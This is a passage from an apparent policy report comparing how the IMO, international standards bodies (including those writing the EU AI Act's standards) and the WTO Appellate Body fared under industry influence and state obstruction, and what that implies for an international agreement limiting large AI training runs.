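The delay is some evidence that shipping companies don't control the IMO, because many shipping organizations wanted an agreement. Schuler (2026) reports in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* that 107 of them urged governments before the December meeting to agree on a workable global framework. The International Chamber of Shipping, the leading shipowners' association and one of the three that InfluenceMap had accused of obstruction, said it was disappointed by the delay. It had an interest in a deal because it hopes that a global charge will replace regional ones such as the EU's.

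The industry was not united, however. Several large Greek shipowners publicly criticized the framework in 2025, and Greece and Cyprus abstained in the October vote on delaying it, while other EU countries voted against the delay. The two abstentions are the clearest sign in the vote of shipowners' influence on governments, but they did not decide the outcome.

The motives of the large registries are harder to judge. The Maritime Executive's *Liberia Tables a Pragmatic Net Zero Proposal for the IMO* (2026) reports that Liberia, joined by Panama and Argentina, proposed an alternative to the framework in April 2026. Registries compete for shipowners, so they may have been defending their customers. They also had reason to fear the United States, and American companies manage both the Liberian and the Marshallese registries from Virginia. The tonnage rule gave the registries' objections more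 weight than those of other small states. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* reports that the framework's supporters had come to doubt they could win with sufficient authority.

The United States and Saudi Arabia got most of what they wanted. MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026) reports that both strongly opposed any mandatory price. The United States proposed a voluntary reward scheme that would count liquefied natural gas as an eligible fuel. The investment option in the new outline is based on an idea from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. A carbon price would discourage the use of fuel that oil producers sell, but the IMO regulates shipping, so the oil producers' success is not capture in the usual sense.

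The timing also suggests that governments were responsible for the framework's postponement. Companies had much the same access to delegations in April 2025, when it passed easily, as in October, when it stalled. The biggest change between those months was the American campaign against the framework. Beveridge & Diamond's *Net-Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year* (2025) likewise notes that support weakened amid threats of retaliation. If the IMO had banned company employees from every delegation, the United States and Saudi Arabia would still have opposed the price, and other countries would still have had to weigh the threats. Industry capture therefore does not explain the outcome in 2025 and 2026, though it may explain part of the earlier delay.

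### Why tankers obeyed the more expensive rule

The IMO's record on oil pollution shows what happens after members adopt a rule. After delivering their cargo, tankers traditionally filled some tanks with seawater for stability and washed out others, then pumped the oily water overboard. By the 1970s this was putting about a million tons of oil into the sea each year.

MARPOL addressed the problem by limiting discharges and requiring equipment. Discharges near coasts could leave no visible trace of oil, and those elsewhere could not exceed 60 liters per mile. The total for a voyage could not exceed 1/15,000 of the ship's cargo capacity, so a tanker carrying 100,000 tons could discharge less than seven of the about 400 tons of oil left clinging to its tanks. Large new tankers needed separate tanks for ballast water, and soon also a system for washing cargo tanks with crude oil instead of seawater.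 Older ones could choose either one.

Mitchell's *Regime Design Matters* (1994) compared how well tankers complied with discharge limits and equipment rules. Tankers frequently broke the discharge limits, but by 1991 about 98 percent of those built since 1980 and 94 percent of older ones complied with the equipment rules.

On cost alone, one would have expected tanker owners to comply with the discharge limits more readily than with the rules requiring separate ballast tanks. The tanks added about $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to each voyage, according to Mitchell's *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (1995). Careful handling of the waste oil, which was enough to meet the discharge limits, could save $17,000 per voyage. Oil companies had also helped to design those limits, in the hope of avoiding equipment rules.

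| | Discharge limits | Equipment rules |
|---|---|---|
| Chances to violate | Every voyage | Mainly when the ship was built or refitted |
| Who could notice | Patrols at sea, or inspectors where tankers loaded oil | Shipbuilders, classification societies, insurers and inspectors in any port |
| Usual penalty | Prosecution, in many cases left to the flag state | Detention in port until the owner fixed the problem |

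It is rarely possible to tell which ship left an oil slick on the open sea. Inspectors in loading ports could catch violators more easily, since a tanker that arrived with clean tanks had almost certainly dumped its oil, but oil-exporting countries had little reason to look. The rule requiring ballast tanks was easier to enforce because anyone who inspected a ship could see if they were missing. An owner who wanted to leave them out also needed a builder, a classification society and an insurer to go along, so the rule prevented most violations before the ship sailed. Port authorities could also detain a ship without waiting for a foreign court, which cost the owner income.

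This comparison is stronger than most evidence about treaties because both sets of rules applied to the same countries and ships over the same years, so differences in power or national interest can hardly explain the gap in compliance. It is also evidence against the skeptics' premise that no treaty design reliably overcomes an incentive to cheat, at least where inspectors can see the violation and a port can detain the ship.

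The study explains compliance better than it explains adoption. Most shipping states opposed the ballast tank requirement and accepted it largely to avoid an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more. The IMO at least partly followed the United States both when it pressed for stricter rules in the 1970s and when it pressed against them in 2025.

The carbon price stalled mainly because of problem structure. Powerful oil producers stood to lose from it and could punish other states for supporting it. Capture may have slowed earlier climate rules, and the tonnage rule, a design choice, strengthened the opposition. Some proposals for an international AI agency use the IMO as a model because it sets standards that governments enforce on private companies. The case suggests that a powerful state can block such standards even when much of the regulated industry asks for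 them.

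## Standards bodies where companies do most of the work

Shipping companies put employees on national delegations at the IMO, but governments adopt its rules. At the bodies that set most international technical standards, company engineers draft much of the text and often help decide how their country votes. A technical standard is a published specification that anyone may follow, such as the dimensions of a shipping container or a method for testing how easily a toy catches fire. Most standards work well and attract little attention. Disputes arise when governments give them legal force, especially if the people who bear the costs had no part in writing them.

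### From a proposal to a legal requirement

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers most products, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers electrical ones. Their members are national standards bodies, one per country, and many of these are private associations that companies pay to join. A standard normally goes through five steps:

1. A national body or a committee proposes it. Two-thirds of the committee's participating members who vote must agree, and at least four or five must promise experts.
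2. A working group of those experts writes a draft. They take part as individuals, but their employers usually pay for their time.
3. The committee revises the draft until it reaches consensus, which means that no important group still opposes a substantial part of it.
4. National bodies vote. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members approve and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. Abstentions don't count.
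5. After a further vote, if the draft still needs technical changes, ISO or the IEC publishes the standard and sells copies.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency, so its members are governments, but companies can pay to join its technical work and they write many of the proposals. The ITU approves routine standards without a formal vote if nobody objects during a comment period.

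A voluntary standard can become hard to avoid. Governments may demand it in the products they buy. WTO rules also require members to base their technical regulations on international standards, except where those standards would be unsuitable for the regulation's purpose. In 2002 Peru won a case against an EU rule that reserved the name "sardines" for one species, because an international food standard allowed the name for other species too.

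The EU relies on standards more directly. Since 1985 its product laws have set essential requirements and left the technical details to European standards bodies. The European Commission can request a "harmonized" standard and, if it approves the result, cite it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow the cited standard are then presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. They may prove compliance another way, but following the standard is easier.

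### Who gets their way

Taking part in standard-setting is expensive, since national bodies charge fees, experts often cover their own travel and a project can last for years. The firms that make the product also have much of the knowledge a committee needs. Whoever brings the first draft has a further advantage. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in AI standard-setting for a long time, describes in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) how companies submit their internal policies as drafts, because a standard close to what they already do is easier to comply with.

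Standards bodies also adopt early choices made by other bodies. About 35 percent of the standards of CEN, the main European standards body, are adopted directly from ISO. For CENELEC, its electrical counterpart, 81 percent come from the IEC.

In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed firms in the United States and Europe to learn which companies win when one private body sets a standard for the whole world. They concluded that success depends heavily on how well a country's own institutions fit the international body. European standards bodies form a hierarchy, in which a single body in each country collects firms' views and passes on news from ISO. American firms deal with hundreds of competing standards organizations, so they often hear about an ISO project late and then pay to adapt. In financial accounting, American firms had the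 advantage because the United States had one dominant standard-setter and Europe did not. A general European talent for standards could not explain this reversal, which makes the argument more convincing.

Mattli and Ngaire Woods, in *The Politics of Global Regulation* (2009), asked when an industry as a whole captures its regulators. They think that preventing capture requires both an open, transparent and accessible procedure and broad, lasting demand for better rules. That demand requires information about the harm, allies with money and expertise, and a shared idea of what to do instead. Open procedures alone help little if nobody outside the industry can afford to use them.

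### Microsoft's document format

In 2005 Massachusetts announced that state agencies would have to store their documents in open formats, which threatened sales of Microsoft Office. OpenDocument, a rival format that IBM and Sun supported, became an international standard the following year. Microsoft took its own format, Office Open XML, to the industry association Ecma International, which submitted it to ISO and the IEC in December 2006 for fast-track approval. Fast-track proposals skip the drafting stages and go straight to a vote by national standards bodies. These bodies had a few months to judge a text of about 6,000 pages.

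| | Needed to pass | September 2007 | March 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participating members in favor | At least 66.7% | 53% | 75% |
| Negative votes among all votes cast | At most 25% | 26% | 14% |

Before the first vote, about eleven countries became participating members of the responsible committee, which made their votes count toward the required two-thirds majority. Most of them voted yes. In Sweden, more than twenty companies, many of them Microsoft partners, joined the national committee just before it voted. A Microsoft employee had offered partners marketing support in return for joining, which Microsoft called that one employee's mistake. The Swedish body annulled its vote because a company had voted more than once.

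The format failed narrowly on one criterion and badly on the other. National bodies had also submitted about 3,500 comments, or roughly one thousand after duplicates were removed. Delegates met in Geneva for five days in February 2008 to work through them, but discussed only a minority and settled most of the rest by a mass ballot. Enough countries then changed their votes for the format to pass, and appeals from Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela failed.

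Of the 32 participating members that voted yes or no, 24 voted yes. If three of those 24 had voted no, the share in favor would have been 65.6 percent, just short of the threshold, so the late joiners may have decided the result. But IBM and others lobbied hard against approval, so this was largely a fight between companies. Users gained something because Microsoft had to document its format and correct some faults. They gained less than one might expect from the vote, because Office 2010 still saved files only in a transitional variant meant for old documents.

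### Industry at the food standards body

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization set up in 1963, writes international food standards. Only governments can vote, but each chooses its own delegates. *Cracking the Codex* (Avery, Drake and Lang, 1993) counted 2,578 participants in the Commission's meetings between 1989 and 1991. About 26 percent represented industry and 1 percent public interest groups. Nestlé sent 38 people, more than most countries.

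Codex votes became more important in 1995, when new trade rules began to presume that national food safety measures are legal if they follow Codex standards. That year Codex members approved residue limits for growth hormones in beef by 33 votes to 29. In 2012 they approved limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs leaner, by 69 votes to 67. The United States and other meat exporters supported the limits both times, and the EU, which bans the substances, opposed them.

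Scientific advisers had judged these limits safe, so the decisions that industry wanted also followed expert advice. Excluding company employees from delegations would probably have changed few votes, since exporting countries had their own reasons to support the limits. However, an industry that has already persuaded its government has little need for a seat on the delegation, and counting the company employees on delegations does not measure that kind of influence.

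### The standards for the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or police investigations, but says little about how to meet them. For example, the risk that remains after precautions must be "acceptable", but the law does not define that level. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to supply the details, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, took on the work. Providers may assess most high-risk systems themselves, so the wording of the standards matters a great deal.

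The committee's membership list is not public, but Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates lobbying, identified 143 members through LinkedIn and other online sources. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together making up 55 percent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for American corporations, including four each from Microsoft and IBM.

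The national standards bodies cast the votes, and civil society is even scarcer there. It accounted for 4 percent of the French AI committee and two of the 89 members of the British one. Large companies can join several national bodies at once. One expert told the group that people from seven countries had voiced similar opinions and turned out to have the same manager.

In its January 2025 *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)*, the European Commission conceded that industry was in the majority but called this a "functional feature" of highly technical work. It put the membership at more than 200. But a year later it told the European Ombudsman, who was examining a complaint from the campaign group, that in a March 2025 questionnaire civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts.

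The two counts are hard to reconcile. Both rely on self-reporting, so a self-employed consultant might appear as "independent" in one and corporate in the other. Neither count measures who does the work. An officer on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow its work and at most five write.

The standards bodies deny that the process is closed. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) reports that JTC 21 has attracted the widest participation ever in European AI standardization. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), an organization for small businesses leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the consumer body ANEC contributed to the first standard from the beginning. But some complaints come from business. Kilian, Jäck and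 Ebel (2025), whose lead author sits on the board of the German AI association, also find unequal influence in the committees and warn that compliance costs will keep startups out of the market.

Large companies lost at least one important dispute. According to an expert the campaign group interviewed, American technology companies pushed for ISO/IEC 42001, an existing standard for managing AI whose editor worked for Microsoft. The standard deals mainly with risks to the organization, whereas the AI Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and rights. The expert thought ISO's definition of risk would have let companies balance human rights against profit. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable, and the committee wrote a new one, EN 18286.

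That dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year. CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline of April 2025 and an extended one in August, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). In October 2025 their boards asked for a small group to finish the six most delayed drafts. They also let standards skip the final vote if the public comment round went well, in which case the committee would not address any comments until the next version. This weakens outsiders' position, because even people who do not belong to a national standards body can take part in the comment round, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains.

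CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on July 12, 2026, and it gained legal effect on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). Companies can use the standard to show that they meet the EU AI Act's quality management requirements. The other standards the Commission had requested were still in development that month.

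By then the EU had postponed the rules themselves. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on July 8, 2026, cites the late standards as one reason compliance had become harder than expected. Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring now start on December 2, 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Those for high-risk AI inside regulated products start on August 2, 2028, a year later than planned.

Some of the campaign group's interviewees suspected large companies of deliberately causing delays to keep the work at ISO. Adam Leon Smith gives more innocent reasons, including that an unusually large and diverse committee had to reach consensus and that there was no established practice to write down. These probably account for more of the delay. European standards take six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*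 (2026), and the Commission's first deadline allowed less than two.

On November 25, 2026, the Ombudsman closed the inquiry without finding maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) concludes that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but encourages the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency. The decision concerns the Commission's conduct and does not determine who dominates the committee.

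### When agreement among companies is enough

Suppose two companies must choose a file format. Each earns 10 if both use its own format, 7 if both use the other's and 2 if they use different ones. They will argue over which format to use, but once they settle on one, neither gains by abandoning it. Customers also want their files to work everywhere. Standards for shipping containers, paper sizes and wireless networks work well for much the same reason.

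Suppose that a safety test costs each company 4 and prevents accidents that would cost the company 1 and outsiders 10. The test prevents more harm than it costs, yet every company on the committee would do better without it. Unanimous agreement among companies is therefore a good sign for a file format but is little evidence that a safety standard is strict enough.

Industry can still write good safety standards if somebody with influence has to pay for accidents. After a boiler explosion killed 58 people at a Massachusetts shoe factory in 1905, the state wrote rules for boilers, and American mechanical engineers published a national code in 1915. Insurers wanted fewer explosions, and manufacturers didn't want different rules in every state.

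Under the AI Act, the Commission has to represent the outsiders, since it can refuse to cite a weak standard. Karen Yeung and a colleague, Shaw, go further and argue that the Commission itself should preside over specifications for politically contested digital products, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. That would reduce companies' control over the text, but the Commission would still need much of their expertise. It used about a dozen officials to review all the draft AI standards in February 2025.

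In the document format case, the fast-track procedure was a design failure that made it easier for one company to influence the outcome. The evidence from Codex shows a strong industry presence but does not establish capture. The AI Act's standards are late mainly because legislators made the law depend on a slow consensus process and left too little time for it, which is also a design failure. Most of these standards are unfinished, so nobody can tell yet whether companies have weakened them.

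Some people propose using international standards to set common rules for AI without a treaty. The record of standards bodies is encouraging on shared terms and test methods, but much less so on how much risk companies may impose on others.

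## The WTO Appellate Body and the blocking of appointments

The Appellate Body, the WTO's appeals court, regularly ruled against the largest economies, and a losing government could not veto the ruling. In 2002, for example, Peru won a case against the EU over sardines. Trade is also a field in which the 2022 review found that treaties work. Yet one member, the United States, stopped the court in December 2019 by refusing to approve new judges, and the court has taken no new cases since.

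### Hard to block a ruling, easy to block a judge

A WTO dispute goes through five steps:

1. The complaining government asks the other one for talks.
2. If these fail, it requests a panel of trade experts, who decide whether the defendant broke WTO rules. The defendant can block the first request but not the second.
3. Either side may appeal on points of law. Three of the court's seven judges hear the appeal and can uphold, change or reverse the panel's findings.
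4. The members, meeting as the Dispute Settlement Body, adopt the ruling unless every one of them objects, including the winner.
5. A loser that doesn't comply within a reasonable time must offer compensation, such as lower tariffs on other goods, or face retaliation that the members have authorized.

The same members appoint the judges, for four years with one possible renewal. Appointments require ordinary consensus, so a single objection can keep a seat empty. Members also can't adopt a panel's ruling while an appeal against it is pending. Once fewer than three judges remained, a government that lost before a panel could block the ruling indefinitely by appealing. This restored most of the veto that losing governments had under GATT.

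While it worked, the Appellate Body changed what powerful governments did. In November 2003 it ruled against American tariffs on steel. The EU prepared to retaliate, and President Bush lifted the tariffs within a month. In 2015 Congress repealed a meat-labeling law after the WTO authorized Canada and Mexico to retaliate.

### How the court lost its judges

The United States at first objected to individual judges. *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body* (Hart and Murrill 2021), a study for Congress, describes three cases under President Obama. In 2011 his administration declined to support a second term for Jennifer Hillman, an American whom the United States had nominated. In 2014 it opposed a Kenyan candidate, James Gathii. In 2016 it blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang of South Korea, complaining of "abstract discussions" in his rulings. WTO members later filled Chang's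 seat.

From 2017 the Trump administration refused to let any selection go ahead, whoever the candidates might be, and the court shrank as terms ended.

| Date | Event | Judges left |
|---|---|---|
| June 30, 2017 | A Mexican judge's term ends | 6 |
| August 1, 2017 | A South Korean judge resigns to join his government | 5 |
| December 11, 2017 | A Belgian judge's term ends | 4 |
| September 30, 2018 | A Mauritian judge leaves after the United States blocks a second term | 3 |
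| December 10, 2019 | An American and an Indian judge's terms end | 1 |
| November 30, 2020 | Zhao Hong of China, the last judge, leaves | 0 |

President Biden continued the blockade, and President Trump has maintained it in his second term. On November 24, 2026, Colombia proposed, on behalf of 132 of the WTO's 166 members, to start filling the seats. It was the 102nd such attempt, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), and the United States refused again.

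### The American complaints and the replies

The fullest statement of the American case is the *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020) by USTR, the office that runs American trade policy. One complaint is about delay. The rules give the court 60 days for an appeal and never more than 90, but from 2011 it often took longer without asking the parties, and some appeals lasted over a year. The judges blamed complex cases and a small staff. Their workload had grown. Early disputes rarely had more than five third parties (other governments that join to give their views), but by 2013 the average for active panels was ten (WTO 2013). Hart and Murrill suspect that the United States minded the lack of consultation more than the lateness. The blockade must have made delays worse, because it left fewer judges to do the work.

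USTR also objects that the court gave opinions on questions it did not need to settle, and expected panels to follow its earlier interpretations unless they had "cogent reasons" not to. Under WTO rules, a ruling can't add to members' obligations, and only the members can adopt binding interpretations. Defenders reply that the treaties are often vague, so judges have to supply some of the meaning, and that governments want similar cases to be decided the same way. All the living former judges wrote in 2016 that a member's disagreement with a ruling did not mean the court had exceeded its mandate.

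The bitterest dispute was over "zeroing", a method of calculating anti-dumping duties. Dumping means exporting a product for less than it sells for at home. Suppose a company charges 100 at home and exports one unit at 90 and another at 110. The dumping margin is

margin = sum of (home price − export price) ÷ total export value

The two differences cancel out, so the margin is (10 − 10) ÷ 200, or zero. With zeroing, officials count the second sale as a difference of 0 instead of −10. The margin is then 10 ÷ 200, and the importer pays a duty of 5 percent.

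The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against zeroing, on the grounds that officials must assess the product as a whole and compare prices fairly. USTR answers that the anti-dumping agreement does not prohibit the method and expressly allows for more than one permissible reading of some provisions. The United States had a reasonable case, and several panels agreed with it before the Appellate Body reversed them. The United States has a similar complaint about the Appellate Body's ruling that government ownership or control alone does not make a company a "public body". That ruling makes it harder to impose duties against Chinese subsidies.

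The United States' losing record is weaker evidence of bias. USTR counts 155 disputes brought against the country, and by some estimates up to 90 percent of those pursued ended in a finding against it. *Litigating Rivalry* (Comerma 2026) counts 165 by September 2025, compared with 98 against the EU, 53 against China and 11 against Russia. But governments pick cases that look worth bringing, and complainants, including the United States, win most of their WTO cases whoever the defendant is.

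The complaints began before President Trump took office. Congress told trade negotiators in 2002 to seek more deference to American agencies, and in 2021 the Biden administration said the United States had been raising its concerns for more than 16 years.

### Appeals that nobody can hear

The WTO's *Annual Report 2023* (2023) lists 25 disputes with appeals pending at the end of 2022. By April 2025, 32 rulings were under appeal, according to the online encyclopedia article *Appellate Body*. Trade lawyers say that a party appealing to the Appellate Body while it cannot hear cases is appealing "into the void".

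The United States also appeals rulings to the Appellate Body, even though it keeps that body from functioning by blocking appointments. In January 2026 a panel found that Inflation Reduction Act tax credits, which paid a bonus for using American-made parts, broke three WTO agreements (Naidu, 2026, *Into the Void*). Washington appealed on February 24, the day it blocked new judges for the 95th time (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). Indonesia likewise appealed a ruling on its raw materials exports, although the EU had offered to have arbitrators hear the appeal (EU, 2026).

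Governments also file fewer complaints. Figures in the WTO's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) work out to about 32 new disputes a year from 1995 to 2004 and 16 a year from 2005 to 2017. There were 38 in 2018, many of them over President Trump's first round of tariffs. Members filed 10 in 2024 and 13 in 2025, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026). Much of the decline came before the Appellate Body stopped hearing appeals. Bown and Mavroidis, in *Things Have Changed* (2024), think the chance that a loser will appeal into the void must have discouraged some complainants. That is plausible, but the effect is hard to separate from the longer trend.

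Rulings that members adopted before the crisis still bind the losing governments, though some are very slow to comply. In November 2026 the United States was still reporting on its progress in implementing a 2001 ruling about Japanese steel. That delay began long before the blockade, so it is better evidence of the old system's limits than of the effects of losing the Appellate Body.

Panel rulings can still be useful without a working Appellate Body. China and Turkey have twice asked the other WTO members to postpone considering a July 2026 ruling on electric vehicles while they negotiate. Howse argues in *Unappealable but not Unappealing* that pessimism about the system without the Appellate Body is overdone. That is fair for governments that want to settle, but a government that wants to keep breaking a rule can now do so without facing authorized retaliation.

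### The substitute court

In April 2020 the EU and several other members set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). It relies on an existing WTO rule that lets two governments send a dispute to arbitration. Participants promise that, while the Appellate Body can't hear cases, they will take appeals against one another to three arbitrators and accept the result. Only participants take part in appointing the arbitrators, so other WTO members can't block the appointments.

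*Supporting the Rules-Based Multilateral Trading System*, a statement MPIA members issued in March 2026, lists 34 participants, including China, Japan, Brazil and Britain. Counting the EU's 27 countries separately brings the total to 61 WTO members. When Vietnam joined in 2025, participants accounted for 59.5 percent of world trade (Alchempro, 2025, *EU welcomes Vietnam to WTO's alternative arbitration arrangement*). The United States, India, Indonesia, South Korea, Russia and Turkey are not on the list.

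The arrangement had produced two awards by the end of 2025. The first, in December 2022, mostly upheld the EU's challenge to Colombia's duties on frozen fries. The second, in July 2025, largely upheld the EU's challenge to Chinese court orders that had stopped patent owners from suing abroad. Both came within 90 days of the appeal. In 2022, arbitrators also decided an appeal between the EU and Turkey over medicines, under a separate agreement between the two. In other disputes the loser accepted the panel's ruling, as China did over its duties on Japanese stainless steel.

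Two awards are too few to judge how well participants will obey rulings that seriously hurt them. Pelc's *Can International Institutions Bypass Spoiler Members?* finds that countries joined the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA) mainly so they could bring challenges. A country that expects to be sued more often than it sues has less reason to join, and the arrangement can't bind it unless it does. Still, the MPIA is good evidence that willing states can keep an enforcement system running after the strongest member has disabled the official one.

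### The Yaoundé conference and the new tariffs

WTO members promised in 2022 to restore a fully working dispute settlement system by 2024, but they missed that deadline. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) finds no reported movement since December 2024. In March 2026 ministers spent a day discussing reform at their conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, without a meaningful outcome. *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems* (Lari-Williams, 2026) calls dispute settlement a "footnote" to that agenda. In the autumn members held information sessions on dispute settlement, including one about making panel rulings final. Many of the reform ideas would leave appeals weaker than before, according to *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement* (Sumana and Van den Bossche, 2025). Van den Bossche was the Belgian judge whose seat has been empty since 2017.

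Meanwhile tariffs have risen sharply. The WTO estimates that by October 2025, import restrictions and similar measures covered 19.7 percent of world imports, up from 12.6 percent a year earlier. Six of the complaints filed in 2025 concerned the Trump administration's tariffs, according to *2025 Had the Most WTO Complaints Since 2019* (2026). Brazil is challenging two newer American duties, of 25 and 12.5 percent. The United States blocked Brazil's first request for a panel in November 2026. It can't block a second request, but if the panel rules for Brazil, it can block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

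A working court would probably not have prevented these tariffs. It could have authorized other countries to retaliate, but China and Canada retaliated in 2025 without waiting for permission, and most of the American tariffs stayed.

### Did strong enforcement provoke the backlash?

In one sense the Appellate Body must have constrained governments, because a government that could veto its rulings would not need to disable it. When the United States lost a case at the WTO, it had to change its laws or accept retaliation. In its report, USTR calls it illegitimate for the country to submit to a rule imposed by "three individuals sitting in Geneva".

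The court was also much stronger than the rest of the organization. Hillman, the judge whom the Obama administration had dropped, told the Senate Finance Committee (2020) that the strength of dispute settlement had helped to unbalance the WTO. A national parliament can rewrite a law if it dislikes a court's reading of it. WTO members can overrule an interpretation by a three-quarters vote, but they have never done so. They also rarely agree on new rules, though USTR exaggerates in claiming that they have agreed on nothing substantive since 1995, because an agreement on customs procedures took effect in 2017. A government that lost an argument about zeroing therefore had little hope of reversing the result by negotiation.

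But strong enforcement can't be the whole explanation. The EU lost cases over bananas and hormone-treated beef, yet it became the court's leading defender. China also lost many cases, and it joined the substitute appeals system. The US may have reacted differently because its governments came to see the rulings as an obstacle to dealing with China, whose economy had grown enormously since it joined the WTO in 2001.

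In November 2019 the other WTO members offered a draft decision on deadlines, judges who stayed past their terms, advisory opinions and precedent, as the South Centre's *Lights Go Out at the WTO's Appellate Body Despite Concessions Offered* (2019) describes. The United States turned it down, arguing that the Appellate Body had ignored clear rules before and might ignore new ones. The refusal suggests that bad procedure was not the main grievance. The concern about ignored rules is real, but a government that reasons this way is unlikely to accept any court with the power to overrule it.

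### Would a majority vote have saved it?

The 132 members that want to fill the seats make up about 80 percent of the membership, so they would easily win a vote. The WTO's founding agreement allows voting when consensus fails, but the dispute rules require consensus for these decisions, and a vote over American objections would have been open to legal challenge. Members never tried to hold one. As in the climate talks, many governments value consensus because it protects them too, and Trade β Blog reports broad agreement on keeping it.

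With majority appointment, the court would have kept hearing appeals, including those involving India and Indonesia, which have not joined the substitute appeal system. It is much less certain that the United States would have stayed in the WTO. President Trump had threatened to leave, as the Alliance for American Manufacturing's *The WTO Does Not Abide by Its Own Rules* recalls, and leaving takes only six months' notice. He might also have kept the United States in the WTO and ignored the rulings. Either choice would have harmed the other members, but they have suffered much of that harm anyway, since the United States can already escape any ruling by appealing it.

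The United States also probably would not have joined a court whose judges could be appointed over its objection. In 1994, Senator Bob Dole supported the WTO only after President Clinton backed a plan to let Congress vote on withdrawal if the organization exceeded its authority three times in five years. The plan was never enacted.

A smaller change would have been to let judges stay in office until their successors arrive, as the International Court of Justice does. This would have kept the Appellate Body open during a deadlock over appointments, although a government that liked the sitting judges could then have blocked their replacements. The negotiators in 1994 were worried about governments blocking rulings, and this rule would probably have caused little argument.

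The court stopped because the United States did not accept its authority and the appointment rules let one member close it for everyone. The substitute has worked on a small scale, which suggests that the flaw in those rules did much of the damage to the other members. No appointment rule, however, would have made the United States accept the court's authority. Writers on AI seldom mention the case, but any proposal for an international body that rules on violations has to settle who appoints its members and what happens if a leading AI state refuses to approve them.

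## How far these records apply to an AI agreement

An AI agreement could cover many things, from reporting accidents to keeping humans in control of weapons. The record of earlier regimes matters most for proposals to limit large training runs, the long computations that produce new models, because such a limit would require the leading states to give up an advantage.

### AI compared with what earlier regimes governed

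| Feature | Advanced AI in 2026 | Closest earlier cases |
|---|---|---|
| States and firms that matter | Two states and a handful of companies | Atomic energy in 1946, CFC production |
| Visibility | Large data centers are easy to find, but what their chips compute is not | Nuclear plants for the buildings, biological laboratories for the work |
| Civilian and military uses | Same chips, and often the same models | Biological research |
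| Reward for cheating | Anything from a few months' lead to a lasting one | Fisheries if the lead is short, atomic bombs if it lasts |
| Ownership | Mostly private | Shipping, chemicals |
| Life of a technical threshold | Probably a few years at most | None |

The small number of players favors agreement. Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, puts Russia as much as four years behind the United States and China, and China's own production of AI computing power at about 4 percent of the American level. These are rough figures from an opinion article, but if they are close, two governments control most of what a limit would have to cover, whereas a climate treaty needs dozens of governments to take part. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, writes that a real agreement would also depend on other states that host chips and cloud services.

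The overlap between civilian and military uses is much less favorable to an agreement. A chip that runs a chatbot can also help plan an air strike. A treaty could define banned military uses by their purpose, as the Biological Weapons Convention does, but governments would then have the same trouble proving a rival's intent.

Private ownership is less of an obstacle than it may seem. Chemical weapons inspectors enter private plants, and port inspectors board private ships. AI companies would want to protect their trade secrets, as American biotechnology firms did in 2001, but not all of them oppose limits. Mahmood notes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development in September 2026.

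Thresholds in an AI agreement would become outdated faster than those in any earlier regime. The IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms of plutonium has lasted for decades because the physics of a bomb does not change. In AI, better methods keep reducing the computing power that a given capability requires. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the requirement for language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations when a treaty was signed would need only an eighth as many two years later, and a limit fixed at the original figure would no longer cover it. The ozone treaty lets members tighten limits by vote, and an AI treaty would need a similar but faster procedure.

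The reward for cheating is the most uncertain feature and may matter most. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a cheater gains T once and then receives only P, because the other state retaliates. If a secret training run produced a permanent lead, the cheater would receive T in every period. Since T is larger than R, the reward for mutual compliance, no threat of later retaliation would be enough. The other state would have to discover the run before it finished. Suppose it does so with probability q, and both states then abandon the agreement and receive P. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

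R ≥ qP + (1 − q)T

which gives q ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). With the payoffs of the deep agreement used earlier (T = 15, R = 6, P = 1), the chance of timely discovery must be at least 64 percent. If T is 50, it must be about 90 percent.

Nobody knows whether a lead in AI would last. Mahmood cites estimates that American labs are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A gap that short suggests rivals catch up quickly, but the gap could grow if AI systems took over most of the research.

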